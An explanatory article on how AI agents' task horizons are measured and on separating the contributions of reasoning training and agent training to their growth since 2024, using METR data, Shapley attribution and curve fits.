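# How much of the growth in AI agents' task horizons comes from reasoning training and how much from agent training

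## How task horizons are measured and how agents are trained

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. A program connects the model to a terminal, browser or code editor, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the model submits its work. Researchers compare agents by their task horizon, which is the length of task that a statistical fit predicts the agent will complete half the time. They measure a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

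While task horizons grew, developers expanded two kinds of training. Reasoning training has a model write out its reasoning on self-contained problems, mostly mathematics and short programs, and rewards it for correct final answers. Agent training prepares it for tasks in which it takes many actions through tools and sees their results. How much each contributed to the growth affects whether developers can improve reasoning without also increasing autonomy. They could do this by holding back agent training if the growth depends on it, but they could hardly do it if reasoning training alone lengthens task horizons.

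*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), from METR, the Berkeley research nonprofit that introduced the measure, offered early hints in favour of agent training. It describes agents as struggling more with long chains of actions than with the skills that single steps require. It also suggests that reinforcement learning aimed at making models more agentic could explain the faster growth since 2024, and that this might be a one-time boost. These are conjectures, and testing them requires being clear about what a horizon measures.

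### Timing people, running agents, fitting a curve

METR began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from a collection called HCAST. They cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another collection, RE-Bench, supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which take a person between one and 30 seconds, so that it could measure models as weak as GPT-2. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and an eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code that makes a trading backtest run 30 times faster.

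Professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks, with bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable timings. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

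The agents attempt the same tasks inside a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a control loop. In METR's basic harness, the model writes one Python or Bash command at a time. The harness runs the command in the environment, such as a virtual machine with the task's files, and returns the output to the model. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool outputs. An automatic scorer marks the result as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task.

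The last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's task horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half. The fitted h and β are the values that make the agent's observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

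Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log h − log t is −2 and the argument of σ is −1.2. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^1.2), about 23%. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, because σ(x) is 0.8 at x = ln 4, about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives a task about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. Anywhere on this curve, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), about 0.55.

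Anyone who reuses a published β needs to know the base of the logarithm. Kwa and colleagues give the formula without a base. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write METR's regression with base 2 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Alexander Barry, in a note on modelling assumptions for METR (2026), gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which holds for natural logarithms. The example's β of 0.6 in base 2 becomes 0.87 with natural logarithms, and the 80% horizon is still 12 minutes. Using 0.6 in Barry's formula without converting it would give six minutes. The example's β is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69 in base 2.

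### What a two-hour horizon means

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier failures can understand.

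A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Horizons therefore grow in large part because particular tasks go from reliable failure to reliable success. Fewer random slips per step would leave much of that growth unexplained.

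The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, in environments that change only when the agent acts. No task involves another agent, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as hidden scoring criteria or a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2, while a job like writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict.

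Task lengths are also based on how long newcomers take. When METR gave contractors some issues from one of its own code repositories, they took five to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor.

### Comparing one model with another

Estimating how much each kind of training contributes to longer task horizons depends on comparing models. For example, one might compare the horizons of two models, one of which had more agent training. The metric supports some of these comparisons better than others.

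METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable agents well. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger version, 1.1, as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 have human timings. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

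Barry's note for METR shows that the fit can behave oddly near that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because the curve no longer had to fit a few careless failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the same model's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because this removed RE-Bench, on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. For most other models, leaving them out changed the horizon by 5 to 10%.

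Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

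For short tasks, the time a human needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for an AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A 15-minute task is hardly harder for an AI than a four-minute one. Growth in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. This weak relationship may be partly because people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit, as Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings.

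The flat stretch covers the horizons of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, the usual baseline in comparisons with reasoning models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). The ratio between two published horizons is therefore still a fair guide to the difference in ability, but the older models' horizons in minutes are less reliable.

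METR's horizons also come in versions, and a comparison has to stay within one of them. Version 1.0 dates from March 2025. For version 1.1 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and moved its runs to different evaluation software. Estimates for older models mostly fell while those for newer models rose:

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
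|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (OpenAI) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is 1.5 times that of o3 in version 1.0 and 1.8 times in version 1.1. Comparing the old figure for o3 with the new one for GPT-5 gives 2.3 times, and a reader could wrongly attribute the extra gain to training. Figures within version 1.1 are not all comparable either. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error, a penalty term that had flattened the fitted curves, and the horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate the correction.

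A measured horizon also depends on the model's harness. Kwa and colleagues gave most models the basic loop, but OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so each got a different harness. The one for o1 had the model draft a plan, propose three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, score all six twice, and run the one with the highest score. Such a harness uses extra inference compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task) and may provide some of the discipline that agent training would otherwise have taught the model. The 39-minute horizon that Kwa and colleagues report for o1 therefore does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

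The human timings are also noisy. Barry estimated for METR that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

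The trend in task horizons is more reliable than any single model's estimate. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, though some of that error cancels when two models are tested on the same tasks, because an unusually easy suite raises both estimates. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the metric's limitations (2026), sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A claim about the effect of a training method needs a larger gap than that, or several pairs of models that show the same effect.

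### From pretraining to agent training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text and code. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge that later versions will use, but when given a request, it tends to continue the text instead of carrying out the request. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses written by people or other models.

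Reasoning training and most agent training use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a reward scores each attempt, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Developers prefer verifiable rewards, meaning scores that an automatic check can compute, such as a comparison with an answer key or a run of a test suite. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because their results are easy to check this way.

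A problem for reasoning training might read: how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The model first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. It might start from 999, subtract the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5, add back the 99 multiples of 10 that it has subtracted twice, and answer 400. The checker compares the answer with the key and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It ignores the chain of thought. In a common scheme the model attempts each problem many times, and the update follows the gradient

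∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where J is the expected reward, x the problem, y everything the model wrote, π(y | x) the probability of its writing that, r the reward and b the average reward over the attempts. Attempts that beat the average become more probable, token by token, and the others less so. Any habit that leads to more correct answers gets stronger along the way, whether or not anyone had it in mind.

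For agent training, the environment might be a copy of an open-source calendar library with a terminal, and the task a user's complaint that adding one year to 29 February crashes the program. The model has to find the responsible function, reproduce the crash, edit the file and run the existing tests. Perhaps the edit breaks something else, and the model must notice and repair that as well before it submits. Tests that it has never seen then decide the reward. The single response y gives way to a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on, with a tool output o after each:

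∇J = E[(r − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)]

Agent training uses the same principle, but each action depends on outputs that the model did not write and could not fully predict. In the calendar library task, the model gets error messages every few minutes that contradict its expectations, whereas it gets no outside feedback while solving the divisibility problem. The reward also gives less information about each action, because a single pass or fail at the end covers dozens of them, and every attempt needs a working copy of the software. Some developers therefore begin agent training with imitation, fine-tuning the model on a stronger model's successful trajectories before reinforcement learning starts.

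METR's tasks have the same form as these exercises, with an environment, a set of instructions and an automatic scorer. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. A benchmark would have to be more realistic than developers' training environments to avoid overstating real-world performance, and that is hard to achieve. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from practice on tasks of this form. That would count as an effect of agent training, but it would help less outside the benchmark.

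Coding problems can be used for either kind of training. Suppose a contest problem asks for a short program to find the longest rising run in a list of numbers. If the model thinks, writes the program once and is graded by hidden tests, this is reasoning training, and it differs from the divisibility problem only in how the checker works. If the model can instead run a draft in an interpreter, see a wrong output and revise, the same problem with the same tests becomes agent training. Similarly, a developer could turn the calendar bug into reasoning training by pasting the faulty function into the prompt and asking for a corrected version in one reply. So when a developer reports "reinforcement learning on code", an outsider can't tell which kind of training took place without knowing whether the model had tools during training and saw what they returned before it had to answer.

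## What it means to divide the credit between two kinds of training

Even when a model's training is fully known, measuring how much each kind lengthened its task horizon requires a comparison. A developer would have to train one base model four ways: with neither kind of training, with reasoning training only, with agent training only, and with both. All four models would then attempt the same tasks in the same harness. The tasks have to match because even the overall trend in horizons is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

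The developer would also have to decide how much training to give the model that gets both kinds. A full amount of each would make it use the most compute of the four, while half of each would keep its total equal to that of the models with one kind. The order matters too, because reasoning training might achieve more before agent training than after it. The model with neither kind is the hardest to test, because a base model can barely operate a harness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that the Russian company Yandex therefore gave all the base models in its comparison the same fine-tuning on agent data before testing them as agents, so even the "untrained" model in such a test has had a little agent training.

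Some published experiments cover part of this design. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) compares two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same base models, one with coding tools and one with written reasoning alone. The models with tools did better at both sizes tested, often after fewer training steps. This comparison covers two of the four models in the design, but it uses reasoning problems instead of long tasks.

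### A worked example

Suppose the full experiment produced these horizons, which are invented:

| Training | Task horizon (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes |
| Reasoning training only | 15 minutes |
| Agent training only | 30 minutes |
| Both | 120 minutes |

Together, the two kinds of training multiply the horizon by 12. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit on a log scale. Adding reasoning training to the base model multiplies the horizon by 1.5, and log 1.5 / log 12 is 16%. Adding it after agent training multiplies the horizon by 4, and log 4 / log 12 is 56%. Reasoning training therefore gets 16% of the credit if counted first and 56% if counted second, although the finished model is the same either way.

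One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among contributors. With two kinds of training, the credit for reasoning training is

½(log h_R − log h₀) + ½(log h_RA − log h_A)

where h₀ is the horizon with neither kind, h_R with reasoning training, h_A with agent training and h_RA with both. Dividing by the total gain, log h_RA − log h₀, gives 36% for reasoning training and 64% for agent training.

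The average doesn't show how much the effect of each kind of training depends on the other. If their effects simply multiplied, the model with both would have a horizon of 10 × 1.5 × 3 = 45 minutes. Its actual horizon is 2.7 times that. On the log scale, reasoning training alone supplies 16% of the gain, agent training alone supplies 44%, and the remaining 40% appears only when a model has both. The Shapley value assigns half of that 40% to each by convention, not because of any experimental result.

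In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues that such a division has no factual basis. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much each man built by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The 40% in the example has the same problem as this comparison of volumes.

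The split also depends on the scale. Measured in minutes, the total gain is 110, and reasoning training contributes 5 of those minutes if it is counted first and 90 if it is counted second. Its average share is then 43% instead of 36%.

Real improvements can also overlap, so that together they achieve less than their separate effects predict. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much various improvements to language models reduce the compute needed for training. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements combined reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Reasoning and agent training could overlap if, for example, both taught a model to check its work. They could also reinforce each other, as in the invented example, if a model needs agent training to gather evidence and reasoning training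 to interpret it.

Published ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what they contribute, often test training stages in only one order. *BIRD-RL* (2026) trains an agent for data tasks in four stages. Its score is 35.2 after imitating examples of reasoning, 39.2 after imitating tool use, 40.6 after reinforcement learning on reasoning and 44.4 after reinforcement learning as an agent. Reinforcement learning on reasoning gets credit for 1.4 points and agentic reinforcement learning for 3.8. But the ablation has no run that skips reinforcement learning on reasoning and keeps the agentic stage, so it can't show how much the finished agent would lose without reinforcement learning on reasoning.

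Earlier papers have used Shapley values to divide the credit for AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) divided improvements in image classification between algorithms, compute and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributed 60 to 95% of the gains in language modelling to greater scale and the rest to better algorithms. Both could average over the orders in which inputs are added because they used a fitted equation to predict performance for any combination of inputs, including combinations nobody had trained. The shares still depend on the starting point. For GPT-3, growth in the number of parameters gets 49% of the credit when the comparison starts from a 2012 network and 64% when it starts from a 2016 one.

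A statement such as "reasoning training explains 36% of the growth" has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen which model without that training to compare against, what other training that model has, and what scale to measure the difference on.

### Past growth, a halt and a late addition

The right counterfactual depends on why someone wants to know. A historian of AI might ask how much of the growth since 2024 would have happened without agent training. The four horizons help answer this, but without agent training, developers would realistically have spent the money on something else. With more reasoning training or a larger base model, their models might have reached a horizon well beyond the 15 minutes of the reasoning-only model in the example.

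A regulator might instead ask what would happen if agent training stopped now. Existing models would keep their skills, and further growth would depend on more reasoning training and better base models. The split of credit for past growth is a poor guide to what would happen, because agent training could deserve 64% of that credit and have little left to contribute, or deserve far less and be the main source of growth from now on. Lewontin warns against the same mistake in genetics. A trait can have a heritability of 100%, meaning genes account for all its variation in a population, and a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely.

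A developer who wants to release a strong reasoner with little autonomy needs to know how much compute someone would need to add agent training later. In the example, adding it raises the horizon from 15 minutes to 120, but the four horizons don't measure the compute required. If agent training needs only a small fraction of the original training compute, leaving it out offers little protection once others can fine-tune the model.

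*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and found that the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The survey predates large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so training for long horizons may require more.

### What else changes between models

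Outside controlled experiments, models that differ in reasoning or agent training usually differ in other ways. Six of these differences matter for the comparisons that follow.

A newer model may start from a better base model, and outsiders often don't know which base a company used. Epoch AI compares o3 with GPT-4o but calls this probably its most speculative pairing, since OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. If so, the comparison would credit reasoning training with gains that came from the base model. Because developers' pretraining data are opaque, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a fully controlled setting to isolate what each training stage contributes. Such a setting can show how the stages interact, but not how much each contributed to a commercial model's performance.

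Reasoning models also use more inference compute. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, requiring them to answer without writing any reasoning first. This removes most of the difference in thinking time, but it also removes the written reasoning through which reasoning training has much of its effect. A small gain under these conditions would therefore not mean that the training achieved little.

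Better harnesses can raise scores without any training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Davidson and colleagues found that an agent harness called LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS also made inference about 80 times as expensive, so the comparison changed both the harness and the spending on inference. Testing every model in the same harness is not completely fair, since some models were trained with a similar one and others were not.

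Pretraining data may already contain agent transcripts, which makes it harder to distinguish a base model from an agent-trained one. Many developers now also add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested such a stage at NVIDIA, using mostly ordinary software data and a small share of agent trajectories. They then gave every version of the model the same fine-tuning and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model scored 59.7% without midtraining, 60.5% after midtraining without the trajectories and 63.5% with them, so the trajectories accounted for most of the gain.

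Midtraining can also make turning a model into an agent seem to take less training than it does, because part of that training happens at an earlier stage. Singhal and colleagues point to Kimi-Dev, a coding model that went through a similar stage and then needed far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the raw base model to reach the same performance as an agent.

A training stage labeled "reasoning" can also contain agent data. Yandex gave the same agent fine-tuning to two versions of its model, one taken before its reasoning stage and one after. The later version scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the earlier one 31.0%. The reasoning stage also included agent trajectories, so this difference is not clear evidence that reasoning training helps agents. When Yandex tried a reasoning stage without tool-use data, the resulting model did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks than a Qwen base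 model given the same agent fine-tuning. Adding agent data to pretraining closed much of that gap.

Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, can give a model skills that come from training its own developer never did. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, the base for the reasoning model R1, had itself learned partly from an earlier version of R1. Developers can also distill other companies' models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It says Moonshot and MiniMax sought agentic coding and tool use, while DeepSeek's much smaller campaign sought reasoning. If this is true, these companies' training reports leave out some of the agent and reasoning training behind their models.

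Finally, the test tasks may resemble the training data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and that most of the 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks are cybersecurity challenges or machine learning engineering. A developer could inflate a measured horizon by buying or generating similar tasks to train on, without copying any of the originals.

### Pricing reasoning training in compute

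Researchers have one established way to estimate how much a training method helps when they lack a clean experiment. Davidson and colleagues call it the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher once it has the new method. If a model without the method would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the method helps as much, on that benchmark, as training with five times the compute.

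Epoch AI estimated this gain for reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, matching o1 would take about nine times the compute of GPT-4o. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

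Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could also separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed roughly equally. On a log scale, an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 for each. But this split again uses only one order, crediting training first and then longer thinking. The separation is also incomplete, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off.

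Epoch AI regards all these figures as highly uncertain. It had few models to compare, and the benchmark questions may have leaked into training data. The Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The estimates may also be too low because they ignore other improvements in pretraining. The gain also varies between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked.

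Converting a compute-equivalent gain into an increase in task horizon would require a curve showing how the horizon grows with pretraining compute when the other kinds of training are held fixed. If ten times the compute only doubled the horizon, then reasoning training with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain would also only double it. The conversion would also assume that reasoning training helps as much with debugging a program over several hours as it does with answering a science question.

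The size of the gain also depends on the models compared. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Epoch AI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o measures the gain from reasoning training on questions a model can answer without acting. In the invented example, that is closest to the step from 10 to 15 minutes. The comparison does not measure the step from 30 to 120 minutes, where reasoning training helps a model that already knows how to work as an agent.

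## The faster growth of task horizons since 2024

Task horizons began to grow faster sometime in 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September of that year, so reasoning training is an obvious possible cause. But developers were also spending more on inference compute and expanding other kinds of reinforcement learning, and later had AI systems do part of their research.

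### From seven months to under four

METR's March 2025 paper reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, on version 1.0 of its tasks. The pace since 2024 already looked faster, perhaps one doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by that point, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on a suite with much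 longer tasks.

Some of this shortening in the doubling time comes from changes to the tasks, not the models. METR measured both GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on two versions of its task suite. On version 1.0, the horizon rises from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5.1 doublings in about 24.6 months, or one every 4.8 months. On version 1.1, it rises from 3.6 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 3.8 months, a month less for the same two models.

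The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes also affects the doubling times. The best models crossed most of it between late 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, and late 2024, when o1's was 39 minutes. A steady rise in ability would therefore have made horizons grow quickly during 2024 and more slowly once they passed half an hour. But Greenblatt's doubling times became shorter in 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain why fast growth continued.

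*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that claims about acceleration need a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, a speed-up that appears on several imperfect scales is better evidence of acceleration than a close fit on one scale.

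### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures. One was its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Another was the logarithm of METR's horizon in version 1.1. It built a third from mathematics benchmarks and a fourth from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for classification problems. It then fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time in years:

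| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the data support it | The pace changes once, at a date the fit selects |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
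| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

METR's horizon is expressed as a logarithm here, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means the horizon itself grows much faster than exponentially.

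Flexible curves often fit past data well but predict badly, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how accurately they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date and measured the error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the earliest cutoff was January 2024. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose the error over the six months after the cutoff as its main criterion.

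It repeated the exercise with the data prepared in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another interpolated a value for every day so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. It then checked the results by dropping single observations or blocks of 10% of the data. Any curve that performed best in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the group of best performers.

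The two separate lines did best across ECI, task horizons and mathematics together. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so their task horizons doubled in a third to half the time. On any one measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so in one step when reasoning models arrived.

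WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line and no acceleration predicting progress best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. If reasoning training had made models better at thinking about code in general, some of the benefit should have appeared here, because a model can still think before each attempt. The lack of acceleration suggests that the gains elsewhere depended on tools, many rounds of feedback or practice with similar tasks, all of which agent training supplies. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

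Progress on the mathematics index also sped up. Its problems closely resemble those used in reasoning training, and few require long sequences of actions, so agent training can't fully explain the acceleration across all three measures.

Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Models began to write long chains of thought, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and inference compute grew. A fit that groups models by this label therefore attributes the effects of all three changes to reasoning training.

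All three measures that accelerated also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The ratios are rough because the benchmark horizons were converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR, but a gap this large suggests that the acceleration since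 2024 is partly specific to the kind of task developers can train on.

### Before or after o1-preview

Knowing when growth sped up could help separate the effect of reasoning training from that of earlier causes. When a line with one bend is fitted to the logarithm of METR's horizons for record-setting models, the bend falls around February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview. Across thousands of refits, each leaving out a random fifth of the models, the median date is in late April, and 95% of the dates are before mid-May. Several models on the faster part of the line, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not produce long chains of thought. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, but it dated the change in METR's horizons to October, when growth sped up by 40%.

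The reply to this argument is to fit separate trend lines to models with and without a chain of thought, instead of a single line whose slope changes once, and to include models that did not set a task-horizon record. The two groups then follow separate trends, and long reasoning again looks responsible for the faster growth.

Both fits can look good because the two halves of a bent line have to meet. If progress jumps and then continues at a steeper rate, a bent line can't reproduce the jump, so the best fit bends too early. A later analysis by Epoch AI, which used data from September 2026, gives a way to estimate the size of this effect. It found that the ECI record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for the others. When OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of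 progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that has to join them would put the bend somewhere between February and September even if nothing had changed before o1-preview, so the early date is weak evidence for an early cause.

The scores of individual models are better evidence. Among the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the top score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the next twelve months, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no growth with one nearly as fast as the reasoning models' 14 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the first year's gain may have been larger than 0.3 points, but this doesn't affect the second year's gain.

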